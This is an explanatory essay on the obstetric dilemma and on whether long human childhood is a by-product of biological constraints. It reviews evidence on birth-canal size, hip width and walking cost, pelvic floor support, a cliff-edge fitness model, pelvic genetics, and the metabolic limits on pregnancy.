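# The obstetric dilemma and whether long human childhood is a by-product of biological constraints

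## Helpless newborns, long childhoods and the question they raise

The obstetric dilemma (also written "obstetrical dilemma") is a proposed conflict in human evolution between a pelvis suited to upright walking and a birth canal wide enough for a large-brained baby. Anthropologists have long used it to explain why human newborns are so helpless, arguing that babies must be born before their heads grow too big, and are therefore less developed at birth. Using it to explain why humans take two decades to grow up goes further. Other explanations involve the mother's energy supply, the slow growth of a large brain, or the value of a long time for learning.

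### The newborn

Newborn humans perceive a good deal but can do very little. Researchers study their perception mostly through habituation. They present the same sight or sound until the baby loses interest, then change it. If interest revives, the baby has noticed the difference, and so must have remembered what came before. From such experiments, Streri, de Hevia and colleagues (2013) conclude in *What do We Know about Neonatal Cognition?* that all the senses work from birth. Hearing is excellent because it already works in the womb. Newborns prefer their mother's voice to a stranger's, and look longer at face-like patterns than at others. In one experiment, newborns grew used to a cube shown at varying distances, then saw it beside a cube of another size, placed so that both cast images of the same size on the retina. The babies looked longer at the new cube, so they had registered the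 cubes' actual sizes.

In *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans*, the developmental psychologist Kliesch (2025) points out that chimpanzees learn to walk between three and five months, when human babies can only lift their heads unsupported. Kliesch puts human walking at eight to twelve months, but the *WHO Motor Development Study*, which followed children in five countries, found a wider normal range for walking alone, from 8.2 to 17.6 months.

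Some of this weakness is in the body rather than the brain. A newborn held above the ground makes stepping movements. These disappear at around three months, when the legs become too heavy to lift, but Kliesch notes that they return if the baby's legs are in water. A baby that cannot walk may therefore have more of the nervous machinery for walking than it appears to have, so what its legs can do is a poor guide to how developed its brain is.

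### From birth to adulthood

Women in nomadic foraging societies first give birth at about 19, according to Cerrito, Burkart and van Schaik (2026), in *Reading hominin life history in fossil bones and teeth*. Among the other great apes, the average age at first birth ranges from 10 in gorillas to 15 in orangutans. A long childhood, meaning the whole period from birth to adulthood, is thus an ape trait that has become even longer in humans.

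The human stages below follow *Evolutionary Perspective in Child Growth*, and the chimpanzee stages follow *Evo-devo of human adolescence*. All the durations are approximate.

| Stage | Human | Chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 2½ to 3 years | 5 years |
| Weaned, but fed by others | a further 3 to 5 years | no such stage |
| Juvenile, largely feeding itself | 3 to 4 years | 5 years |
| Adolescence | 3 to 5 years | no such stage |
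| Youth, before the first offspring | 4 years | 2 years |

The chimpanzee column adds up to about 12 years. For most of its first year, a young chimpanzee stays on or close to its mother's body. According to field observations compiled in *Great Ape Childhoods* (Vlaeyen, van Boekholt and colleagues, 2025), it does not leave her for the first three to five months, tries solid food at about six months, and moves from her belly to her back at about seven months. It starts to travel independently at around three years and stops riding on her at four or five years. Weaning usually comes at about the same time, though some chimpanzees nurse until seven.

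Humans wean earlier than chimpanzees, though they do nearly everything else later. Cerrito and colleagues put weaning among foragers at about two and a half years and the average gap between births at 3.7 years. The chimpanzee gap is about 80 percent longer. A human mother can have her next baby so soon because fathers, grandmothers and others help feed the previous one. The weaned child still lacks the teeth and dexterity to feed itself, and stays dependent until about eight. Growth researchers call this stage "childhood" in a narrow sense. Many of them also end "infancy" at weaning, which would make a chimpanzee's infancy longer than a human's. It is simpler to define infancy as the first two years of human life, regardless of when weaning happens.

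Adolescence is the most doubtful entry in the table. *Evo-devo of human adolescence* identifies the stage by its growth spurt and finds no human-like spurt in any living ape. Cerrito and colleagues argue that most large-brained species have a growth spurt, which is hard to detect because its timing varies, and that the human one is just more pronounced.

### Altricial and precocial

Zoologists place newborn animals on a spectrum from altricial to precocial. Altricial young, such as rats, are born undeveloped and dependent. Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues (2012), in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality*, list the usual signs of altriciality in mammals: large litters, short pregnancies, and newborns that are mostly hairless, need outside warmth and often have closed eyes and ears. Precocial young, such as horses, are born well developed, with working senses, and soon move about much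 as adults do.

Species can mix precocial and altricial traits, so researchers sometimes classify the same animals differently. Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, call most non-human primates precocial because their young have open eyes and can move right after birth. Vlaeyen and colleagues call primates altricial because their motor skills emerge gradually. Human newborns are especially hard to classify because they are born with open eyes after a long pregnancy, usually one at a time, but cannot even cling to their mothers.

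In his 1944 book *Zoologie und das neue Bild des Menschen*, the Swiss zoologist Adolf Portmann described the human newborn as a helpless nest-fleer, an animal built to leave the nest but unable to do so. He called this condition "secondary altriciality". It is secondary because human helplessness evolved from the more precocial state of earlier primates, unlike a rat's, which dates back to early mammals.

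### Portmann's case for the first year

Portmann began from the rule that mammals with specialised bodies and large brains, among them hoofed animals, seals, whales and apes, bear few young after long pregnancies. Their newborns are close to small copies of the adults, with similar proportions and movements, and can already use the basic elements of their species' communication. A human baby that followed the rule would be able to stand upright and say a few words at birth. Children reach that stage about a year after birth, so pregnancy would have to last about 21 months. Portmann warned against treating this figure as exact, since it depends on how closely one expects a newborn to resemble an adult. Burkart and colleagues judge from later measures that he set it too high.

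He then asked what a child gains by spending that year outside the womb. On his timetable, babies sit up at five or six months, imitate words at nine or ten, start applying the solution of one problem to another at about the same age, and stand freely at eleven or twelve. Each step involves the child's own effort and imitation of other people. Conditions in the womb are much the same for every member of a species, but outside it each child meets particular people and events, so its own experiences affect its development while its brain and body are still taking shape.

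Portmann anticipated the objection that standing might have to wait until after birth because a fetus has no room to develop it. He replied that quail develop everything they need for standing in 16 or 17 days inside an egg, without any practice. This answers the objection but does little to support his own case. If a bird can acquire such a complicated skill with no experience of the world, a child might also be able to, and other people might just happen to be around while it learns to stand.

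Language makes a better case, since children have to learn the particular language they speak. Portmann drew on the Moscow researcher Nadia Kohts, who counted 23 different sounds in a young chimpanzee and heard all of them from her own son by his seventh month. The boy imitated a word in his eighth month, but the chimpanzee never imitated any of the sounds it regularly heard. Some language learning happens before birth, however, as Streri and colleagues report that newborns already prefer their native language to others.

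Dunsworth and colleagues present Portmann's view as a hypothesis that early birth was adaptive, meaning that natural selection favoured it because it benefited the child. Portmann himself was more guarded. He claimed only that early contact with the world corresponds to typically human behaviour, and denied saying that it causes that behaviour. In his view, an animal open to so many ways of living also meets the world unusually early. This observation is compatible with almost any account of why babies are born when they are.

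The more common view is that early birth is a forced compromise. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn proposed that babies are born early because the head must fit through the birth canal, an argument that *There is an obstetrical dilemma* defends. Dunsworth and colleagues propose in their EGG hypothesis ("energetics of gestation and growth") that birth happens when the fetus comes to need more energy than the mother can sustain. In both accounts, pregnancy would last longer without the constraint, and whatever the child learns in its first year outside the womb is a side benefit.

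### Three questions

Writers on human helplessness often treat three questions as one: why birth comes when it does, why development afterwards takes so long, and what that time now does for the child. A good answer to one does not necessarily answer the others.

The timing of birth, whatever explains it, accounts for at most a small part of long childhood. If pregnancy lasted 21 months, Portmann's high-end estimate, about one year of growth would move into the womb. The child would be born able to stand and talk, but would still need about 18 years to reach the age at which foragers first give birth. Chimpanzees are also evidence for this, because they are more capable at birth than humans but still take about 12 years to start reproducing. Cerrito and colleagues treat helplessness at birth and long childhood separately. They think that human babies quickly make up their lag at birth, and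 they attribute the slow development that follows to the size of the adult brain.

Explaining why childhood is long does not explain how those years affect the child. If large brains cannot mature any faster, that would account for the length of childhood, but we still would not know whether a child kept warm but alone for those years would turn out much the same.

A milder confusion is also possible, in which compatible explanations are treated as rivals. According to *Humans as inverted bats*, the literature makes this mistake with hypotheses about human birth, some of which explain how it works while others explain what a feature is for. Kliesch makes a similar point about helplessness. Limits on birth may have produced less mature babies, who needed more elaborate care, and the demands of that care may in turn have favoured larger brains.

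### Where a trait came from and whether it is needed

An adaptation is a trait that natural selection favoured because of what it does. A by-product of constraint is a trait that exists because something else limited evolution, not because selection favoured it. If a by-product later becomes useful, biologists call that use a co-opted function.

The skull of a newborn baby is a good example. Its separate plates are joined by soft seams, which let them shift and overlap during birth so that the head can pass through the canal more easily. Young birds and reptiles have these seams too, as Charles Darwin observed in *On the Origin of Species*, although they only have to get out of a broken egg. The seams arose from the way skulls grow, not as an adaptation for birth, and only later became useful to mammals in labour. Even so, a baby whose skull had already fused would be in serious trouble during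 labour.

An animal may now depend on a trait that began as a by-product. And even if a trait is very useful today, that does not prove selection ever favoured it for that use.

Cerrito and colleagues regard the stage in which others feed a weaned child as a by-product of the gap between early weaning and the age at which children can feed themselves. The anthropologist Barry Bogin has argued that the delay is itself adaptive. Even if Cerrito and colleagues are right, children spend those years talking, playing and watching adults, and may have come to depend on doing so.

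Kliesch's own hypothesis is one explanation of how such a dependence could arise. Because babies cannot reach or fetch things, they learn to interact with the world through the people around them. When a baby reaches for a toy and an adult hands it over, the failed reach becomes a request, which can then develop into pointing. On this account, much of human social learning grows out of months of being unable to move around, regardless of whether the pelvis, the placenta or something else originally caused that immobility. The hypothesis may be wrong, but it coherently explains how a by-product of biological constraints could become something that development relies on.

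The idea that learning is a co-opted function of early birth is also much easier to defend than the claim that selection favoured early birth for the sake of learning. As Burkart and colleagues point out, the second claim requires the benefits of extra time outside the womb to outweigh the drawbacks, and a more helpless baby takes more effort to keep alive. A co-opted function doesn't have to meet this condition, because the baby is born early anyway and development only has to make use of the time.

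The body can use a feature without needing it, and whether it needs the feature depends on circumstances. A baby delivered by planned Caesarean section doesn't pass through the birth canal, so its skull plates don't need to overlap, but it still needs the seams between them because its brain has to grow. To find out whether a feature could safely be lost, we have to consider each of its functions separately and ask whether something else could perform it.

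This becomes a practical question for a brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain that is detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. An emulation isn't limited by a mother's pelvis, the placenta or the energy available from food. If those limits are the only reason humans develop slowly, an emulation could skip the slow development. But if the years of dependence have also become the means by which people acquire language, judgement or values, an emulation free of those limits would still have to acquire them. The distinction would matter a great deal for an emulation that began from a newborn's brain, but hardly at all for an emulation of an adult, whose brain already carries the results of a childhood.

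## The birth canal as a limit on the newborn's head

### Washburn's argument

Washburn coined the term "obstetrical dilemma" in 1960, in a popular science article about tools and the evolution of the brain. Parts of the idea were older. As Haeusler, Grunstra and colleagues (2021) note in *The obstetrical dilemma hypothesis*, the anthropologist Wilton Krogman had blamed difficult births on upright posture and big heads nine years earlier. Washburn joined the parts into one argument, which goes roughly like this:

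1. As early human ancestors took to walking upright, they evolved a shorter ilium, the broad upper blade of the hip bone.
2. A shorter blade brings the hip joint closer to the joint between the hip bone and the spine, which makes the birth canal shallower from front to back.
3. Brains later grew much larger, and so did the heads of newborns.
4. Birth now favoured a roomier canal, while walking still favoured the short hip bone.
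5. Evolution resolved the conflict through delivery "at a much earlier stage of development", when the head is still small enough to pass. A baby born at that stage is helpless.

The anatomical part of the argument is sound. Haeusler and colleagues compare human and chimpanzee pelvises, scaling both by the size of the ball of the hip joint. On that scale, the entrance to a woman's birth canal is 93 percent as wide as a chimpanzee's but only 61 percent as deep from front to back, so humans lost mostly depth.

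From the 1990s, however, anthropologists mainly discussed width. They reasoned that hip joints set close together save energy in walking, and that this keeps the canal narrow. Most critics have also tested the width version, as *Take it to the limit* points out, although Washburn's own argument was about the shortened hip bone. Much of the original argument could therefore still be right even if studies find no disadvantage to wide hips. Some indirect evidence also suggests that depth matters more. Across 24 populations, the average depth of the canal's entrance varies less than its average width (a standard deviation of 0.44 cm against 0.73 cm), and the same is true further down. Haeusler and colleagues infer that selection constrains depth more strongly, though a dimension might also vary little just because its growth is steadier.

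The last step of the argument is the weakest. The birth canal limits the size of a newborn's head, but a small head does not necessarily contain an immature brain. To infer immaturity from size, Washburn has to assume that a brain must reach a certain fraction of its adult size before a baby can do what a newborn ape does. Washburn also never explained what "earlier stage" meant. Many readers took it to mean a shortened pregnancy, though human pregnancies are slightly longer than those of other great apes.

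### How much larger the canal would have to be

Dunsworth and colleagues, who favour the energy explanation of birth timing, asked what would be needed to deliver a baby with a brain as developed as a newborn chimpanzee's. A chimpanzee is born with about 40 percent of its adult brain size. Human babies reach that fraction about seven months after birth, according to an essay by Dunsworth in the magazine Sapiens, so pregnancy would have to last about 16 months. If a slightly larger birth canal would be enough to deliver such a baby, and a larger canal has little disadvantage for the mother, then the canal is a poor explanation of why birth does not come later.

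Their figures are 375 cubic centimetres for the newborn brain and 640 for a brain at 40 percent of adult size. Treated as spheres, whose diameter is (6V/π)^(1/3) for volume V, the two brains measure 8.9 cm and 10.7 cm across. The larger brain has 70 percent more volume but is only about 1.7 cm wider, an increase of less than 20 percent.

Dunsworth and colleagues estimate the extra room needed at about 3 cm, which is more than this geometry supports. Haeusler and colleagues list average canal diameters of 10.0 to 12.5 cm. Even if every diameter had to grow by a fifth, in proportion to the head, that would add only 2.0 to 2.5 cm. An increase of 3 cm would require a canal that was already about 15 cm across.

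The figure of 640 cubic centimetres may also be too high, since it implies an adult brain of 1,600. *Take it to the limit* gives the newborn's brain as 28 percent of the size of its mother's. If the newborn's brain is 375 cubic centimetres, the mother's would be about 1,340, and 40 percent of that is about 536. A sphere of that volume is 10.1 cm across, only 1.1 cm wider than a sphere with the volume of the newborn's brain.

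These corrections help the critics' case, because a smaller expansion should be easier to evolve. But the sphere represents only the baby's head. Haeusler and colleagues report that shoulders sometimes get stuck behind the mother's pubic bones when a baby weighs more than 4.5 kg, and a typical seven-month-old is far heavier than that. The pelvis can also expand only slightly during birth. The tip of the sacrum (the bone at the base of the spine) can swing back by 2 cm at most, and the joint at the front of the pelvis loosens by about 3 mm on average.

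### Whether wide hips make walking costly

The textbook argument that wider hips make walking take more energy treats the pelvis as a lever. When a person stands on one leg, body weight tips the pelvis down towards the unsupported side, and muscles on the outside of the standing hip, the abductors, pull it level again. If the body's load acts at a distance R from the hip joint and the muscles pull at a distance r, the muscles need a force equal to the load multiplied by R/r. The traditional model takes R to be half the distance between the two hip joints, so wider hips mean a longer R, more muscle force and more energy spent per step.

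Warrener, Lewton and colleagues (2015) tested this in *A Wider Pelvis Does Not Increase Locomotor Cost in Humans*. They measured the oxygen use of 41 men and women on a treadmill. For 26 of them, all recreational runners aged 20 to 35, they also took MRI scans and recorded the forces and movements of each step. The traditional model predicted R poorly. Half the distance between the hip joints was 8.8 cm for the average woman, but R measured during walking was only 5.5 cm. Hip width accounted for about 5 percent of the differences in R between people, which could easily be due to chance.

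Hip width did not predict energy use either, accounting for under 2 percent of the variation in walking and even less in running. Women used 2.19 joules per kilogram per metre walked, and men 2.14. Women's abductors used about a third more energy because they pull from closer to the joint, but these muscles account for only about 6 percent of the energy used in walking, so the difference adds perhaps 2 percent to the total.

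They also measured the distance between the ischial spines, two bony points that jut into the middle of the canal, and found that it was 11.3 cm in women and 9.6 cm in men. Yet the women's hip joints were hardly further apart than the men's (17.6 cm against 17.2 cm). A canal can therefore be 1.7 cm wider, as much as the sphere calculation requires, with little change in the distance between the hip joints. The measurements fit two interpretations. Warrener and colleagues take them as evidence that childbirth has not compromised walking. Haeusler and colleagues take the similar hip spacing as a sign that selection has kept the distance between the hip joints near its best value in both sexes, even as the rest of the pelvis diverged.

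The sample is also small. With 25 walkers, hip width would have to explain about 16 percent of the variation in the energy used in walking to be statistically significant, and nobody expects an effect that large. When Haeusler and colleagues fitted separate lines to the men and women in the same data, energy use rose with hip width among the women but not among the men. They admit the sample is too small to trust these lines.

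A second dispute followed the same course. In *Hip width and metabolic energy expenditure of abductor muscles*, Kramer and Sylvester used a computer model of muscles and bones and concluded that wider hips do not raise the energy the hip abductors use. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* reanalysed their data from 348 trials by 23 women and found that energy use did rise with hip width. Adjusting for body mass, height and speed reduced the slope to about a third of its original value, but it remained statistically significant (p = 0.017).

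*Testing the limits* examined much larger changes, widening the hips by 20 to 40 percent. The abductors worked harder and other muscles worked less. Energy use rose, but the increase was within the normal variation between people, and the paper concludes that width alone imposes no meaningful disadvantage. However, that variation is the wrong comparison for an evolutionary argument, because selection can act on a much smaller disadvantage if it consistently affects people with wide hips over many generations.

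Wide hips therefore seem likely to make walking take slightly more energy, but the evidence comes mostly from reanalyses of small samples. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* argues that we should expect a weak effect, since more than four million years of upright walking will have removed the pelvises that were very bad for it. This may be true, but it also means that measurements of living people can hardly count against the hypothesis. Tests on level treadmills also leave out carrying loads, rough ground and injury, any of which might matter more than the energy used in an ordinary step.

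### The pelvic floor

The modern version of the dilemma relies less on walking and more on the pelvic floor, a sheet of muscle and connective tissue across the bottom of the pelvis. In an upright animal, it helps hold up the abdominal organs and, during pregnancy, the fetus. A larger birth canal means a larger sheet under the same load. If the pelvic floor gives way, the womb, bladder or bowel can sink into the vagina (prolapse), or the woman may lose control of her bladder or bowels.

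On this view, a small canal is an advantage because humans stand upright, regardless of how much energy walking takes. Haeusler and colleagues describe the clinical evidence as mixed: several studies found more pelvic floor disorders in women with wider pelvises, and others found no link. Age, previous births and the curvature of the spine also affect the risk, so the effect of the bones is hard to isolate. A computer simulation avoided this problem by changing only the size of the pelvic floor, not its tissue, and larger floors sagged disproportionately.

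Newborn bats weigh between 10 and 45 percent as much as their mothers, and female bats have a gap at the front of the pelvis where males usually have fused bone. *Humans as inverted bats* connects this gap with hanging upside down, since a hanging bat's pelvic floor does not need to hold up its organs and its pelvis can therefore be open.

The same trade-off may explain the canal's awkward shape. A human baby usually has to turn during birth because the canal's entrance is widest from side to side, while its lower part is longest from front to back. According to *The evolution of pelvic canal shape and rotational birth in humans*, the baby would not have to turn if the entrance were also longest from front to back, but the pelvis would then be less stable for standing upright. Making the lower canal even longer from front to back would support the organs better but make birth harder.

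It is less clear how strongly selection acts on any of this. Pelvic floor disorders become more common with age, and those that begin after a woman's last child have little effect on how many children she has. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* argues, however, that the disorders also occur in young women, including some who have never given birth, and that without medical care they were probably often severe or fatal.

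### Why difficult births persist

Why has selection not widened the birth canal slightly, if that would save lives with only modest drawbacks? Labour is obstructed when the baby stops moving down despite strong contractions. Haeusler and colleagues give estimates of how often this happens, ranging from 1.5 percent to over 17 percent of births depending on the region and the definition, and attribute about 65 percent of cases to a mismatch between the baby's head and the mother's pelvis.

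In 2016, Mitteroecker and colleagues proposed an answer called the cliff-edge model, which *Humans are not unique* outlines. Bigger newborns are healthier and more likely to survive, and smaller canals have advantages for the mother. Fitness, meaning the number of surviving offspring, therefore rises as the head fits more tightly in the canal, then drops sharply once the head can no longer pass.

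A simplified version shows how this works. Let d be the size of the baby's head minus the size of the canal, measured in standard deviations, and suppose that d follows a normal distribution with mean μ. When d is zero or less, the baby passes and fitness is 1 + b·d, where b is the advantage of a slightly tighter fit. When d is above zero, fitness is 0. If φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability, average fitness in the population is

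Φ(−μ) + b[μΦ(−μ) − φ(μ)].

Suppose the whole population shifts slightly towards a tighter fit. Per unit of the shift, each birth that still passes, a share Φ(−μ) of the total, gains b in fitness, while a share φ(μ) become too tight to pass and each lose a fitness of 1. Average fitness peaks where the total gain equals the total loss, at φ(μ)/Φ(−μ) = b.

| Advantage of a tighter fit (b) | Best average fit (μ) | Births obstructed |
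|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −2.72 | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | −2.05 | 2% |
| 0.09 | −1.75 | 4% |
| 0.20 | −1.26 | 10% |

With b at 0.09, the average that gives the population its highest mean fitness leaves 4 percent of births obstructed, even though each of those births has a fitness of zero. A population with an average of −3 would have about one obstructed birth in 700, but its mean fitness would be 0.73 instead of 0.80, because everyone else would have smaller babies than they could have delivered or larger canals than they needed. Vercken, Wellenreuther and colleagues (2012) make the general point in *Don't Fall Off the Adaptation Cliff* that when a trait varies and fitness falls more steeply on one side of the optimum, selection does not bring the average to the value that is best for an individual.

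The model shows that a steady rate of obstructed birth is compatible with natural selection. It does not predict that rate, because b is chosen to fit and nobody has measured it. It also assumes a perfectly sharp edge, with no rescue by midwives or surgeons, and an advantage that rises steadily up to that edge, whereas real babies do better with size only up to a point. The model assumes that a tighter fit is an advantage but does not explain why. The advantage could come from pelvic floor support or from walking that uses less energy, but it could also come from the better survival of large babies in a species whose canal was small for some other reason.

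The rate of obstructed births also depends on how much d varies. If women with large-headed babies also tended to have large canals, d would vary less, and selection could bring its average closer to the limit with fewer obstructed births. Halving the spread of d while keeping the same advantage per centimetre would cut obstructed births from 4 percent to under 2 percent.

### A genetic study of 31,000 pelvises

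Most of the evidence so far comes from studies of a few dozen people each. In *The genetic architecture of and evolutionary constraints on the human pelvic form*, Xu, Kun and colleagues (2025) studied 31,115 people from UK Biobank, a research database that links genetic data, health records and body scans. The researchers marked landmarks on 293 X-ray scans by hand, trained a neural network to find the same points on the rest, and derived seven measurements of the pelvis. Three describe the birth canal: the width of its entrance, an oblique length across the entrance, and the angle beneath the pubic bones.

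Common genetic variants accounted for between 32 and 48 percent of the variation in each measurement, so there is ample genetic variation for selection to act on. For most of the skeleton, the same variants have much the same effects in men and women. Only the angle beneath the pubic bones clearly departed from this pattern, as one would expect if childbirth had shaped it separately in women.

The links between canal size and measures of health and movement were mixed. An odds ratio below 1 means that the outcome is less common in people with larger canals.

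| Outcome | Canal measurement | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Faster walking pace (self-reported) | Oblique length | 0.96 |
| Faster walking pace (self-reported) | Pubic angle | 0.92 |
| Back pain | Pubic angle | 0.87 |
| Arthritis of the knee | Pubic angle | 0.83 |
| Arthritis of the hip | Pubic angle | 1.27 |
| Prolapse (women) | Entrance width | 1.21 |

Entrance width, the measurement closest to the one at issue in the earlier walking studies, showed no significant link with walking pace. In a comment published with Science Media Centre Spain's *A genetic study of the human pelvis* (2025), the anthropologist Nicole Grunstra reads the results as evidence that the canal's depth affects movement and back pain. That would fit Washburn's original argument better than the later one about width. But the scans are flat images, so they capture depth only indirectly, and walking pace was self-reported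 and does not measure energy use.

The result for the pelvic floor is more consistent. Xu and colleagues also calculated genetic scores for about 200,000 women whose pelvises were not in the first analysis. Women with genes for a wider pelvic entrance had higher odds of prolapse (odds ratio 1.04) and incontinence (1.03). These effects are tiny, but genetic scores capture only part of the differences in width.

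Women with genes for narrower canals, on the other hand, had more emergency Caesareans. In a Finnish database of births, the team also found a genetic correlation of −0.4 between canal size and labour obstructed by the shape of the mother's pelvis. As expected, they found no such correlation with labour obstructed by the baby's position, since a baby can lie badly in a pelvis of any size. Together, these results are the best evidence yet that living women face a trade-off between giving birth and supporting the pelvic floor.

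Xu and colleagues also looked for ways evolution might have eased the problem. They found a genetic correlation of 0.22 between the width of the canal's entrance and adult head width, and women with genes for wider canals had slightly heavier babies. Since a child inherits half its genes from its mother, a large-headed baby would tend to have a mother with a wide canal. Such matching would narrow the spread in the cliff-edge model.

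However, the researchers inferred the match between mother and child from adult head width and birth weight, without measuring any newborn's head. The correlation also does not show that selection matched heads to canals. Genes that make bones broad throughout the body could produce the same pattern, even though the researchers allowed for height.

Researchers found no link between the size of a woman's birth canal and the length of her pregnancies. This counts against the idea that a mother's own pelvis determines when she gives birth. It is weaker evidence about the distant past, because selection could have changed the timing of birth for the whole species without leaving such a link among women today.

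### Modern care, diet and posture

Some critics, including Dunsworth (2021) in *There Is No Evolutionary “Obstetrical Dilemma”*, reject the dilemma altogether. They blame much of the difficulty of childbirth on how modern societies manage it, including unhelpful birth positions and too much intervention. *Squatting, pelvic morphology and a reconsideration of childbirth difficulties* belongs to the same movement. The critics are right that the Caesarean rate is a poor measure of how many babies do not fit through the birth canal. According to *‘Everyone in my family has C-sections’*, more than a fifth of births worldwide and nearly a third of those in the United States are by Caesarean, and the reasons include hospital practices as well as head size.

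Warrener and colleagues suggest that diet is another cause. Farming brought food that was rich in energy but poor in nutrients. Girls who grow up malnourished or short of vitamin D can develop small pelvises, while plentiful food during pregnancy produces large babies. In one comparison they cite, the head was too big for the pelvis in 6 percent of deliveries of unusually large babies, compared with 2.1 percent of similar deliveries of smaller babies. If both changes are recent, we could learn little from today's rates of obstruction about the conditions in which the human pelvis evolved. Warrener and colleagues concede that this is hard to test without good records of births among hunter-gatherers.

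Haeusler and colleagues respond with the available records, which show 667 maternal deaths per 100,000 births among the Aché of Paraguay, 1,022 among the Hadza of Tanzania and at least 1,300 among the Hiwi of Venezuela. Giving birth lying on the back cannot explain these rates, and two systematic reviews found that upright positions did not significantly shorten labour or reduce the need for assisted delivery. The rates show that birth is dangerous without hospitals or farming, but they are weaker evidence that the pelvis is the cause. Bleeding and infection kill more mothers, and obstructed labour directly causes only an estimated 8 to 17 percent of maternal deaths worldwide.

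Women have larger pelvic canals than men despite having smaller bodies, and defenders of the dilemma take this as evidence of selection for childbirth. *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion* reports the same difference in Neanderthals. Dunsworth suggests instead that female hormones and the size of the female organs widen the canal as it grows. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* replies that this is compatible with selection, because genes shape bones through hormones anyway. It adds that across primates and other mammals, the pelvises of the two sexes differ more in species whose newborns are large for their mothers. This second point is stronger, since hormones alone would not explain why the difference increases with the newborn's relative size.

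Diet and evolution can both contribute to obstructed births. In the simplified cliff-edge model, 4 percent of births are obstructed when a population has the average fit that selection favors. If a change in diet made babies larger within a generation or two, and the average fit tightened by half a standard deviation, the share would rise to nearly 11 percent. Diet would then be responsible for most of the obstructed births, but only because selection had already brought the average fit close to the point of obstruction.

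Defenders of the dilemma have conceded a different point, which matters more for explaining why babies are born helpless. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* argues that the conflict over the size of the canal is real, but drops the claim that a shortened pregnancy resolved it. It acknowledges that the canal was one of several influences on the length of pregnancy, and that what triggers human birth is still unknown.

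## The mother's energy supply as a limit on pregnancy

The mother's energy supply, rather than the birth canal, might determine when babies are born. A fetus needs more energy as it grows, and all of that energy comes from the mother, who can eat, digest and pass on only a limited amount each day.

### The crossover and the EGG hypothesis

In 2001, the anthropologist Peter Ellison proposed that labour begins at a "metabolic cross-over", when the fetus needs more than its mother can deliver. *Take it to the limit* outlines the mechanism:

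1. Late in pregnancy, the fetus needs energy for its growing brain and for the fat reserves it will live on just after birth.
2. The placenta cannot deliver enough. Fatty acids in particular pass through it too slowly.
3. The fetus begins to starve, and its level of the stress hormone cortisol surges.
4. The cortisol sets off contractions of the womb.

After birth the baby lives on milk, which Ellison considered a far more efficient way to deliver nutrients than the placenta.

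Ellison was also one of the researchers behind the EGG hypothesis, which Dunsworth and colleagues presented as an extension of the crossover. It places the limit in the mother's metabolism as a whole rather than in the placenta. Earlier research had suggested that people cannot sustain an energy use of more than 2.0 to 2.5 times their resting rate. Pregnant women already use about twice their normal resting rate by the sixth month, and Dunsworth and colleagues argue that they then level off because they have reached this limit. The fetus's energy needs keep growing exponentially, however, and by nine months they are close to pushing the mother past 2.1 times her resting rate. She probably could not sustain another month. Birth relieves the strain because babies grow more slowly than they did as fetuses.

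In Scientific American's *How to Apply an Evolutionary Hypothesis about Gestation to Your Pregnancy*, Dunsworth distinguishes the crossover, which is about what starts labour in a particular woman, from the EGG hypothesis, which is about why a species has pregnancies of a certain length. One could be right without the other. For example, natural selection might have set the length of pregnancy so that most mothers can meet its energy demands, while some unrelated signal starts labour. But the original EGG paper also describes labour as beginning when the fetus's demands overtake the mother's supply, so evidence about individual women is relevant to the hypothesis.

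Ellison's evidence came from differences between pregnancies. Women with less body fat or lower metabolic rates have shorter pregnancies, and women at high altitude can give birth earlier. When mothers eat more, their babies are bigger and fewer arrive preterm. Some disorders of the fetal brain are associated with longer pregnancies, perhaps because the brain needs less energy. These findings are consistent with a crossover but could have other explanations. Poor nutrition and thin air strain a pregnancy in several ways, and a fetus with an abnormal brain may fail to produce the hormones that help start labour.

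### The calculation behind the ceiling

Metabolic scope is daily energy use divided by resting energy use. For pregnancy, researchers add the energy that goes into new tissue, and divide by the resting rate outside pregnancy:

scope = (E + F + P) / R

Here E is the energy the mother uses in a day, F and P are the energy stored as new fat and protein, and R is her resting rate when she is neither pregnant nor breastfeeding. The EGG hypothesis rests on a study of 12 British women. At week 36, their average figures in kilocalories per day were

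(2,689 + 181 + 33) / 1,446 = 2.01.

The same calculation gives 1.57 before pregnancy, 1.77 at week 12, 1.96 at week 24 and 2.00 at week 30. Between weeks 30 and 36, the women's energy needs rose by only 12 kilocalories a day. Dunsworth and colleagues interpret this plateau as a ceiling.

The scope depends a good deal on which resting rate is used as R. By week 36 the women's resting rate had risen to 1,804 kilocalories, and dividing by that figure would give a scope of only 1.61. Much of the rise to 2.01 therefore comes from the extra energy a pregnant body uses at rest.

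A plateau in energy use also does not necessarily mean that women have reached their maximum. Women may move less in late pregnancy because they are heavy, short of breath or in pain, and would then use less energy than they could. The British women were still storing 181 kilocalories a day as fat at week 36. Some of that fat belonged to the fetus, but a mother who is still adding to her own reserves could presumably supply the fetus with more energy.

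### Twelve studies of pregnant women

*Take it to the limit* repeated the calculation for all 12 usable studies of energy use in pregnancy, including the British one, which together covered 303 women from eight countries. On average, scope rose steadily until the end of pregnancy. Besides the British study, only two showed anything like a plateau, and in one of those the women had reached their maximum within the first three months.

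The highest average scope in each study ranged from 1.86 in the Netherlands to 2.39 in Sweden. In four of the 12 studies, the average scope had passed the supposed ceiling of 2.1 by week 36. Of these, a Gambian study had the most extreme value for the stage of pregnancy, 2.33 at about week 20, but it included only six pregnant women and compared them with a separate group of non-pregnant women.

There is some evidence that mothers economise on energy. Women in a Nepalese study, who did hard physical work, started with a high scope of 1.92 and needed only about 60 extra kilocalories a day late in pregnancy, compared with about 700 for the Swedish women. *Impact of energy availability and physical activity on variation in fertility* describes the same general pattern, with energy use rising most in well-fed, fairly sedentary populations. But if all women were approaching the same ceiling, the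 studies should become more alike as pregnancy goes on, and they do not. The spread in scope between studies was 0.47 outside pregnancy (1.48 to 1.95) and 0.53 for the pregnancy maximums.

In six of the studies, the mother's extra energy use near the end of pregnancy was smaller than the fetus's estimated needs. The two curves had therefore crossed before the women gave birth. The women must have made up the difference by saving energy elsewhere, for instance by resting more.

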